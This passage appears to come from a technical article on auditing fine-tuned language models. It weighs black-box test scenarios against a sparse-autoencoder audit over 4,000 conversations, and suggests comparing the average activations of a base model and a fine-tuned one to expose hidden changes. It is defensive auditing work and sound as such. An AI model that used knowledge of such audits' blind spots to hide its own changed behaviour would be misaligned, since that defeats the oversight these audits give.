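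Critics of black-box tests usually object that they find only what somebody thought to ask about. The audit with autoencoders has a similar limit, because the engineer chose the 4,000 conversations. It can still reveal a change in a subject that none of the test scenarios covers, as long as some text activates the relevant latents. This matters more for a team that builds on a stranger's fine-tuned model, because the team has no training data to read and little idea which subjects to ask about. If it has the original base model, it could reasonably calculate the average activation difference between the two models before writing any scenarios.
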